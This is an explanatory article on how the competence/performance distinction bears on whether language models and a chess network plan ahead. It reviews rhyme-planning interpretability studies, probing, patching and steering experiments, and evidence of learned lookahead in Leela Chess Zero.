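# Competence and performance in judging whether a system can plan

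## What competence, performance and planning mean

Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Linguists drew the distinction for human speakers in the 1960s, and researchers now apply it to language models, the AI systems that produce the text in chatbots. Planning means choosing earlier steps because of what they lead to later. The distinction is especially useful for studying planning because experiments on planning in language models seem to contradict each other.

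Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 600 problems about stacking three to five colored blocks in a required order. GPT-4 solved about 34% of them, and the people tested did substantially better. Two years later, the AI company Anthropic examined the inner workings of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it had picked the rhyme word "rabbit" before writing the line that ends in it (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

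These were different models, and the block-stacking score is now out of date. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, which solved 97.8% of the problems, according to The Decoder. But a system may score well without looking ahead, and one that scores badly may still be able to.

### Knowledge and its use

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the two terms in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence was a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance was "the actual use of language in concrete situations". For an ideal speaker with unlimited memory and no distractions, performance would match competence. Real speakers abandon sentences partway, make slips, and lose track of what they were saying.

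One of Chomsky's examples begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most English speakers get lost around the second verb, though they can work out on paper that the students recognized a boy and the boy pointed out a man. The phrase is grammatical, and Chomsky argued that linguists could not exclude such cases by adjusting particular rules. He attributed the difficulty to memory, because a listener has to remember each unfinished clause while the next one begins. "The cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" also has two relative clauses, but each part is complete before the next begins. A listener with a small, fixed memory could in principle follow a chain like this of any length.

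Chomsky added that speakers' reports about their knowledge may be wrong, so a linguist must infer competence from what people say and their judgments about sentences. He also denied that a grammar is a model of how anyone produces a sentence. That denial has become less influential in work on machines, where researchers can examine a system's internals and "competence" has come to mean something closer to a working mechanism.

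The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He defined competence as what a system knows, meaning the "internal rules and states" that account for an ability, and performance as how the system behaves when prompted to express that knowledge. He granted that the theoretical status of the distinction is still under debate, but defended it as useful. He also accepted that many failures do reflect a lack of competence, as when an English speaker cannot follow a conversation in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

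Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the word "knowledge" because someone could object that applying the distinction to a machine then assumes that the machine knows things as people do. They define performance as how well a system's observed behavior meets the standard of success for a task, and competence as its internal capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions. Conditions are fair when the mechanism for the ability can run without interference from auxiliary factors, which are demands or limits that a test imposes but that are not part of the ability. They also rule out luck, so a model gets no credit if the correct answers merely happen to be very common words.

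A defender of a model can call any failed test unfair by blaming an auxiliary factor, but the excuse is weak until someone names the factor, removes it and tests again. Firestone describes two cases in which psychologists did this. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when experimenters removed the need for motor control by showing them objects floating in mid-air, the babies stared longer, as if surprised, which revealed some knowledge of gravity. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, which made it more credible that he lacked the ability to learn it.

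Some researchers set a stricter standard, also based only on behavior. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) require a competent model to answer correctly across a whole family of problems, at every size and in every equivalent wording. They gave models lists of statements about who stands in front of whom and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the questions correctly in the original wording, but it answered both of two equivalent wordings correctly in only 56.8% of the usable pairs.

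Under a strict reading of this condition, Chomsky's reader would not be competent in English, since he also starts to fail once the nesting gets deep enough. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that a failure on their test does not reveal its internal cause, so I think the two usages are compatible in practice. Jiang and Zhai measure how far a model's reliable behavior extends, while Millière and Rathkopf ask what the model could do without the obstacles.

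### Four combinations of mechanism and result

A system may or may not have the mechanism, and either way it may pass or fail the test, which gives four cases. An example in *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) covers all four. Maha is driving home from work on a route she knows by heart when her partner phones and asks her to pick up the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is now.

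| | Maha reaches the school | Maha does not reach the school |
|---|---|---|
| **She has a map** | She works out a route from the map. | Construction has closed every road to the school. |
| **She has no map** | She turns right at every corner, which in this town happens to lead there. | She knows only her usual route and gets stuck. |

The construction is a mask, a factor that makes a system fail a test although it has the mechanism being tested. Turning right at every corner is a mimic, because it produces the signs of route planning although Maha never represents a later stretch of the trip. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate a mask with a student who knows the material but fails out of anxiety, and a mimic with a student who passes by cheating.

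Yetman concludes that no behavior is diagnostic by itself. Observing more trips would help, since the right-turn habit fails in another city or when someone blocks one of the turns. But a driver who tries every road will also reach the destination eventually, even without a map.

Yetman's variation in which Maha's map is slightly wrong doesn't fit the table well. She has the right kind of mechanism, but the mechanism itself causes the failure, so calling the error a mask would be too generous. Language models can plausibly fail in this way too, and we can't tell from a score alone whether a failure is like the faulty map or like a closed road.

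### Two senses of "can plan"

People who say a system can plan may mean that it produces valid plans or that it uses lookahead, which is an internal representation of a later step or outcome that causally affects an earlier choice.

Valmeekam and colleagues use "valid plan" in the standard sense of automated planning, a branch of AI that long predates language models. A problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. A valid plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Suppose a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have the blue block on the yellow one. The rules forbid picking up a block that has another on top, so a valid plan first moves the red block to the table and then puts the blue block on the yellow one. A program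 can check such a plan action by action, and the result doesn't depend on how the system arrived at the plan.

A system with lookahead would move the red block because it represents the later step of lifting the blue one. A system without lookahead could follow a fixed rule of putting every block on the table and then building the required stack from the bottom up. That rule solves every problem of this kind, though often with more moves than necessary. Conversely, a system might represent the right later step but name the wrong block in its answer.

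Researchers have had to define what would count as lookahead in a language model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions. Given an input of *n* tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), the model must hold a representation that causes it to write a particular token beyond the next one, at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1. The same representation must also cause the model to write a context in which that token fits. They argue that being able to predict a model's later words from its internal state is not enough, because a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 has a very predictable future but does not need to plan. Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a similar pair of requirements. Some internal element must represent the future token, and weakening that element early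 on must affect the token when the model reaches its position.

Both definitions concern words a model will write. A model could meet them for a line of verse and still have nothing comparable for moving blocks, where a later step depends on how earlier actions have rearranged them.

### Writing one token at a time

A token is often a word or part of a word. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". A forward pass is a single run of the network from input to output. In each pass, the model processes the text so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

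The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. They build up layer by layer, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write as

*h*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + *F*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*h*<sub>ℓ−1</sub>).

Here *h* is the running state at some position in the text, and *F*<sub>ℓ</sub> is what layer ℓ computes from that state and adds to it.

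A system built this way could still look ahead, because the procedure restricts what comes out at each step, while the activations can hold information about later words. People also speak one word at a time, and they can plan what they will say. In an online discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gave a small example. Someone asks Claude what to call a person who studies the stars, and Claude answers "An astronomer". The choice between "A" and "An" depends on the noun that follows, and the researcher reported that Claude arrives at "astronomer" first and works back to "An". Later forward passes can also draw on activations from earlier positions, so a word that the model prepares at the end of one line can remain available throughout the next.

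None of this shows that a given model looks ahead in a given task. Training rewards good prediction of the next token, and a model can predict well by looking ahead or by relying on familiar word sequences.

A model can also plan in writing. In a chain of thought, it writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, and each later pass takes that reasoning as part of its input. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, contrast this with latent planning, which stays in the activations. Millière and Rathkopf compare a direct answer to mental arithmetic and a chain of thought to working with pen and paper. OpenAI trained o1 to use long chains of thought, so its success at stacking blocks is weak evidence of how much lookahead fits into a single pass. Claude, by contrast, had its rhyme word in place without any written plan.

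A model's written reasoning is not a record of its computation. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. But they found that it had used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. Chomsky's warning that speakers' reports about their own grammar can be wrong applies here too.

### Probes, patching and steering

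Researchers have to examine the activations to find latent planning. Ma and Rui did so with rhyming couplets. In one, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the second might end in "night".

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to identify the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and tested them on 200 more. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The activations may carry a trace of "fright" that has no effect on anything later.

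Activation patching tests whether the model uses the rhyme information at the line break. The researcher runs the model on a first line with a different rhyme, copies the activations at the line break into the "fright" run, and checks whether the second line now ends in the other rhyme. Probing and patching can give different results. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models that Ma and Rui tested, probes could detect the rhyme at the line break, but patching there had almost no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the best layer redirected the rhyme in 63% of the samples.

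Van Duijn and colleagues give a common way to score a patch, with activations from a run that yields the target answer going into one that does not:

effect = (*P*<sub>patched</sub> − *P*<sub>altered</sub>) / (*P*<sub>original</sub> − *P*<sub>altered</sub>).

Each *P* is the probability of the target answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and 0.1 after one about the Colosseum. If copying some activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run raises "Paris" to 0.7, the effect is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so those activations account for most of the difference in probability between the two runs.

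In steering, a researcher strengthens or weakens a feature during a run and observes what changes. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's activations that tends to represent one concept. Yetman describes how researchers raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its original value, after which the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even identified itself as the bridge. To study planning, a researcher would weaken the feature for a word that the model seems to be planning to write and check whether the words before it also change.

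Negative results from these methods are harder to interpret than positive ones. A probe may fail because it is too simple to read information that the network can use. An intervention may change nothing because a second pathway produces the same behavior. Yetman points out that researchers can investigate this by running the model again on the same input and disabling a different pathway each time.

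## Lookahead inside language models, and signals that only resemble it

Researchers can often read a future word or topic from a model's activations before the model writes it, but this by itself is not lookahead. Much of the research on telling the two apart uses rhyming verse, because a rhyme narrows down the last word of a line but leaves the earlier words open.

### Two conditions for latent planning

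Hanna and Ameisen's first condition, which they call forward planning, is that a representation causes a later word. Their second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes a context in which the word fits. A model that writes "An" because it already represents "astronomer" would meet both conditions on a very small scale.

A model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 fails the first condition if it works out each number only when it gets there, even if a probe accurately predicts the later numbers. To show forward planning, researchers have to change the representation and find that the later token changes with it.

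The second condition excludes a subtler case. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which satisfies the first condition. But the model writes "is" before "Austin", and it can predict "is" without knowing the capital. The "Austin" representation almost certainly does nothing to produce "is", so the model is not looking ahead.

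This second condition is also harder to test. Most contexts leave room for many words, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that it is hard to quantify whether a context suits one particular word. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure this. They count planning as successful only if the representation has a causal effect on the later word and the words in between make that later word more likely. A researcher can test the latter by removing the last word of a finished line and seeing how well the rest of the line predicts it.

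### The rhyming experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence that a language model meets both conditions is the "rabbit" couplet, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it complete the couplet. Taking the most likely token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

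The model could have written the rhyming line in two ways. It could have improvised, writing most of the line without regard to the ending and then looking for a word that both rhymed and made sense. Or it could have planned, with a candidate for the last word ready before it began the line. The researchers expected improvisation.

The individual units of a language model are hard to interpret because they usually take part in many unrelated computations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of those units using 30 million features, few of which are active at any time. They could then trace which features contributed to the word "rabbit", and which earlier features contributed to those.

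Features that contributed to the model writing "rabbit" were already active at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. Features active on the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The "rabbit" features then fed into others near the end of the second line that raise the probability of writing "rabbit".

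Because the transcoder only approximates Claude, this trail was a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by steering the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote toward the other candidate, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature found in another poem. They tried this second intervention at one token of the prompt at a time, and it affected the final word only when applied at the line break. The effect therefore had to last through a whole line, whereas an intervention just before the final word would have shown little more than a push on the next token.

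They then traced the line's fourth word, "like", to the same "rabbit" features, which had activated other features that are typically active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" also removed the comparison. This makes sense because hunger can literally be a habit, but it can't literally be a rabbit. The model's candidate for the last word had therefore affected an earlier word, as the second condition requires.

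To test whether this was specific to one poem, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model's second line ended in "the peaceful night" without injection. With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Some lines were less natural, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude. One line counted as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so that feature may represent the animal more than the word.

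The 70% figure measures how often the model wrote toward a word that the researchers had inserted, not how often it plans without intervention. The researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan, but they can't tell which. They also chose their examples from the cases where their method worked, and they report that it gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can look ahead in verse and sometimes does, but weak evidence about how often.

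### The line break in open models

Claude's activations are not public, so Ma and Rui ran their rhyme probes and patches on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, three model families that anyone can download.

A probe might succeed on couplets because activations always contain some trace of the words to come. Ma and Rui tested this on the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. They let the models continue 1,200 passages and trained probes to predict the token one or more places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than guessing from overall word frequency. The probes were far more accurate on the couplets, even though the rhyme word came an average of eight tokens after the line break.

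So the models hold more information about a coming rhyme than about an ordinary word at the same distance. But part of that information may be about a word they have already read. "Fright" and "night" rhyme, so if the activations at the line break merely contain a copy of "fright", a probe can use it to narrow down the ending. Ma and Rui raise this possibility themselves.

The signal was stronger in larger models. They compared a probe at the line break with one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) to 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, they could not distinguish the gap from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it was clear in the largest model of each family.

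The patching experiment used five pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", with 20 completions for each pair. Each prompt also included the opening words of the second line. In one successful case, a model given "fright" continued "and hoped that" with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" from the other prompt.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word itself worked well in the early layers and largely stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth. Its peak of 63% came at layer 33, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, because the position that controls the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break partway through the network. No other model showed it. When they replaced the activations of all layers at once, the share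 of completions that took on the other rhyme was as follows:

| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Two controls make it unlikely that the patches worked just by disturbing the models. Patching the rhyme word with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, rarely produced the other rhyme. Steering showed the same pattern as patching. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 redirected 85% to 95% of the rhymes, while in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering worked only at the last word.

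Ma and Rui then looked for how the rhyme reaches the line break. Attention heads move information between positions, each giving more weight to some earlier positions than to others. At the line break, three heads gave at least 95% of their weight to the last word of the first line. Patching one, two or three of the highest-ranked heads had almost no effect, but patching the top five redirected 46% of the rhymes.

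A stricter test isolated what those heads take from the rhyme word. The researchers ran the "fright" prompt with only the activations at "fright" replaced by those from "fear", and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then ran the original prompt again and inserted only the saved outputs. This redirected 57% of the rhymes, about 90% of the 63% redirected by replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The 90% is rough, since it rests on five prompt pairs and its margin of error extends past 100%.

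This is good evidence of forward planning in Gemma-3-27B. It doesn't establish backward planning, because Ma and Rui counted rhymes and did not test whether the patch also changed the words before them.

The near-zero results show only that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B make little or no causal use of the line break when they choose a rhyme. Patching the last word of the first line shows that their rhymes depend on the activations there. The models might use "fright" only when they need a rhyme, which would be improvisation. Or they might use it throughout the second line to choose words that lead to "night", which would be lookahead without a separate planning site. Patching the last word can't distinguish between these, because it changes what the model has in effect read.

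### Testing the words before the rhyme

Maar and colleagues' experiment comes closer to separating the two. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters on ten families of rhymes. For each family, they averaged the activations near the end of 85 first lines. To turn one rhyme into another, they computed the steering vector

*v* = 1.5 × (*ā*<sub>new</sub> − *ā*<sub>old</sub>),

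where *ā* is the average for a rhyme family, and added it to the activations at a single token. They tried both the last word of the line and the line break, and kept the position and layer that worked best for each model.

Steering at the last word produced the new rhyme about as often as the models produced an ordinary one, except in the models that were worst at rhyming. Steering could also change the words leading up to the rhyme. Given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "light", it kept only the first two words and wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

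Maar and colleagues then removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model supply the missing word. Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match, so it should recover the original word only if the rest of the second line suggests it. Every model recovered the word more often than chance. The researchers conclude that implicit planning occurs in all models with at least 1 billion parameters.

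That conclusion is probably too strong. A first line about a palace makes a second line about royalty more likely, so the second line may end in "king" without any plan to rhyme. Steering is the better test because the first line stays the same while the intended rhyme changes. But Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters in a similar way and found little backward planning in couplets.

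The conflict with Ma and Rui is smaller than the word "universal" implies. They read the earlier results as showing that most of the open models Maar and colleagues tested can be steered at the last word of the line but not at the line break, which agrees with Ma and Rui's own patching results. The remaining disagreement is over whether control from the last word counts as planning. It does if the words leading up to the rhyme change to suit it, but the evidence for this in open models is mixed.

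The case for improvisation looks stronger in smaller models. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He injected a feature for a new rhyme word at the line break and let the model write the next line. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the injection had little effect beyond the next token. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends on the poem's own rhyme.

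When Jacopin excluded every line containing the injected word, the number of lines ending in the new rhyme fell from 17 without steering to zero with it. Before this exclusion, the number had risen from 21 to 38 out of 720. But a line that starts with "around" may well repeat it at the end, and the first count treated such a line as a success even though no plan had been carried through to the end of the line.

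The choice of features could still have explained the result. Lindsey and colleagues had found theirs by tracing back from a finished line, while Jacopin had to select features that directly promote a given word, and a plan might use different ones. So he ran a test without features, using pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word before the line break. He copied all the activations at the line break from one poem to the other. The rhyme changed to that of the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the rhyme word, but it had no measurable effect on the next rhyme.

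The patch left the rhyme word in place, so Gemma 2 2B could still have gotten the rhyme from it, as the small Gemma-3 models seem to do. Jacopin could run this last test only on Gemma, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of cases on poems of the required form, which left little for a patch to redirect. In an earlier version of the paper, he concluded that the models improvise. After criticism from reviewers, he now says only that he did not recover the planning site, and he considers the size of the models a likely explanation.

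He also points out that Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they steered. In his own tests, the best strength varied by a factor of 25 between setups, so someone who repeated the experiment at a single strength could easily miss a real effect.

### Decoding the future without testing its use

Some researchers have claimed planning on the basis of decoding alone. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted properties of the whole response, such as its length, the number of steps in a math solution, the animal that would appear in a story, and the option that the model would choose after explaining its reasons. They did better than the baselines, including on prompts from a different dataset. Under the paper's definition, this kind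 of success is sufficient for response planning.

The objection is that a probe may be detecting information about the prompt rather than a plan. Hard math problems take more steps than easy ones, so if the activations reflect a problem's difficulty, a probe can use that to predict the number of steps, even if the model never determines the number in advance. Testing the probe on other problems doesn't rule this out, since difficulty predicts length there too.

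Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. These estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions, and those from models without fine-tuning were close to useless. The researchers see this as a gap between what a model has planned and what it can report. The same result would be expected if the models carried the information but never used it. The researchers accept that the causal question is open.

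Hanna and Ameisen tested one of these results causally. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. Like Dong and colleagues, they could predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, their probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (F1 measures classification accuracy from 0 to 1).

They then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a second prompt that had led to a different animal. If the decoded information determined the animal, the second prompt's animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they patched, and most of the time the original animal did not change.

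As with the couplets, this test is limited because the rest of the prompt was intact, and the model might have used it to choose the same animal again. Hanna and Ameisen grant that several representations may share the work, and that Llama-3-8B, the one model they had in common with Dong and colleagues, responded more than the others. But their second argument does not depend on patching. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" do not lead to a fox in particular. This would therefore be another case like "Austin" even if the model had chosen the animal before it began the sentence.

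Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for planning at the scale of a paragraph. They too define planning by decodability, so they count a model as planning the next paragraph if someone can decode information about that paragraph from the model's activations before the model writes it.

They used two methods on Llama 3.2 3B, both starting from the activations at a paragraph break. In the first, they transplanted those activations into a copy of the model that had no other text to go on, and let the copy write. In the second, they trained a simple linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of a paragraph, which another program turned back into words. They scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph that the model had actually written:

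| What produced the text | Mean similarity |
|---|---:|
| A copy with no information | 0.20 |
| The transplanted activations | 0.43 |
| A copy that saw the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| The trained map | 0.55 |
| The model with the full preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break were thus about as informative as seeing the next five tokens. Results were weaker for an outline of the whole document, where the researchers could often recover the general subject but few details. In Gemma-2-9B, most of the information about the next paragraph's topic appeared at the break itself, with little just before it. If the model plans paragraphs at all, it seems to plan them one at a time.

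Transplanting is more informative than an ordinary probe because the model itself turns the activations into text. But the copy has only those activations, while the original model can also use the whole prompt. In one experiment, the prompt told the model to write about cleaning a house and then about either kidney disease or monster trucks. If the activations at the break make monster trucks the more likely topic, that may show only that the model has kept track of an instruction. Pochinkov and colleagues concede that a complex enough probe may infer plans that aren't there, and they leave to future work the question of whether the signals they found are causal.

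A fairer test compares the activations with the text that produced them. Jung, Kim and colleagues made this comparison in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (October 2026). They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. A separate AI model then divided the stories into more than 23,000 events and labeled each by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship between characters or the external world. An event could have more than one label. Human annotators checked a sample. The researchers then used probes at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events.

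In every model, the probes beat a baseline based only on how common each label was, for at least four events ahead. By Dong and colleagues' definition, this would count as planning over a long stretch of story. But Jung and colleagues also trained predictors whose only input was another model's numerical summaries of the text so far. The activation probes clearly beat both of the main text predictors only for the next event. Beyond that, much of what the probes detected could be what the story so far makes likely. For example, a quarrel makes a reconciliation more probable, whether or not the model has planned one.

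Even the advantage for the next event is fairly small, at 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1), and a better text predictor might reduce it further. Jung and colleagues also note the difference between pre-caching, in which a model computes something now because it will be useful later, and breadcrumbs, in which information that serves the present word happens to be useful later as well. Probing can't show which of the two is happening.

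They then steered two of the models along the direction their probe had learned for events that change relationships. In OLMo-3.1-32B, pushing one way along it raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and pushing the other way lowered it by 24. Doubling the strength produced larger effects, but some stories became repetitive or contained no events. This shows that the direction can influence a story. But they applied the push at every token, so the experiment doesn't show that the activations at the end of one event determine the next event.

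Probes were more accurate in Gemma-4-31B than in any of the other models, but strong steering in either direction lowered the share of relationship events and made much of the text incoherent. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was a difference between the models or a poor choice of layer and steering strength.

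## Correct lookahead that does not reach the output

To show that a system's poor performance hides an ability to plan, researchers must find a problem that it fails while the correct lookahead is active inside it. This is hard to do with rhyming couplets because they have no single correct ending to look for. A chess puzzle has one winning move and a known best line after it, so researchers can look for those future moves in a network's activations even when the network plays a different move.

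### Lookahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. In normal play, a search program explores possible continuations and runs the network on each position it reaches. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied only the policy network, without the search. This network takes a board and gives every legal move a probability in one forward pass, so any lookahead had to happen in its activations. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

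Leela's network is a transformer, like most language models, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board and it processes them all at once. Its final score for a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about future moves would also be stored at the squares of those moves, so they looked for it there.

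They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Some puzzles can be solved without lookahead, by a simple rule such as taking an undefended queen, so they discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong, because they had no reason to expect its activations to contain the best line. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6. A pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. Without the rook move, White would just lose the knight.

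For activation patching, the researchers made a second version of each board with one small change, such as an extra piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's, so that the patches would target whatever Leela has that the weaker network lacks. They then patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. For a move with probability *p*, the log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

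At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. By comparison, patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's landing square in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square in the late layers. This order is consistent with the network working out what the third move achieves and then using the result to choose the first.

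Jenner and colleagues also found that head 12 in layer 12 carries the information back. When it updates the landing square of the first move, it often gives a lot of weight to the landing square of the third. Setting that one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

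Finally, a probe could read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy. This alone would be weak evidence, like the probing results for stories and paragraphs. But the patches show that the network uses the information on these squares, so the three results together are good evidence of lookahead.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, but higher than that of a probe on a network with random weights. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, and head 12 in layer 12 was again involved. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares of one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one line.

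The effects depended heavily on which side captured which piece. The fifth move's square mattered a lot when the opponent captured each of the first two pieces the player moved on the square where it landed, and barely at all when the fifth move captured the piece that had just moved. Even in three-move puzzles, head 12 in layer 12 was important mainly when the opponent captured the moved piece on its landing square. This pattern occurs in 83% of Jenner and colleagues' filtered puzzles and 47% of the original ones, so their filter happened to favor the positions where this mechanism is strongest.

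Jenner and colleagues' main tests used only puzzles that Leela had solved, so it would be risky to assume that its lookahead works on every board. When Leela fails a puzzle, the lookahead itself may have failed.

### Solutions lost in the last layers

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading a move choice from each layer of the network. To read layer 5, for example, they switched off everything the later layers add and passed the activations straight to the part of the network that produces move probabilities. This technique, the logit lens, was originally developed for language models. Leela rescales its activations after every layer, so the researchers kept those rescaling steps in place.

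The network never has to produce a move from a middle layer, so such readings might be meaningless. To check, the researchers had the layers play chess against one another. The ratings rose from 351 for the input alone to 1,117 at layer 11, 1,670 at layer 13 (the second to last) and 2,268 for the full network. The readings are therefore real chess choices, though the middle layers generally play much worse than the full network.

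A middle layer sometimes gives the correct move when the full network doesn't. In one chess puzzle, the winning move is a rook sacrifice on g4. It had a probability of 88% at layer 10 and still had 61% at layer 13. In the final output it had 12%, while another rook move, which leads to a roughly even position, had 40%.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when the network ranks the right first move highest at some middle layer but not at the output. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been made.

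They then repeated all three lookahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The winning move usually still has some probability in the output, so a patch can lower that probability.

- **Patching.** The third move's landing square again stood out in the middle and late layers, though the effects were somewhat smaller. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could use for this test, patching it lowered the log odds by more than 95% of patches to random squares did.
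- **The attention head.** Cutting the single weight from the third move's square to the first lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, as in the solved ones. In 61.6% of cases it had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 weights together.
- **Probing.** A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Part of this gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten ones.

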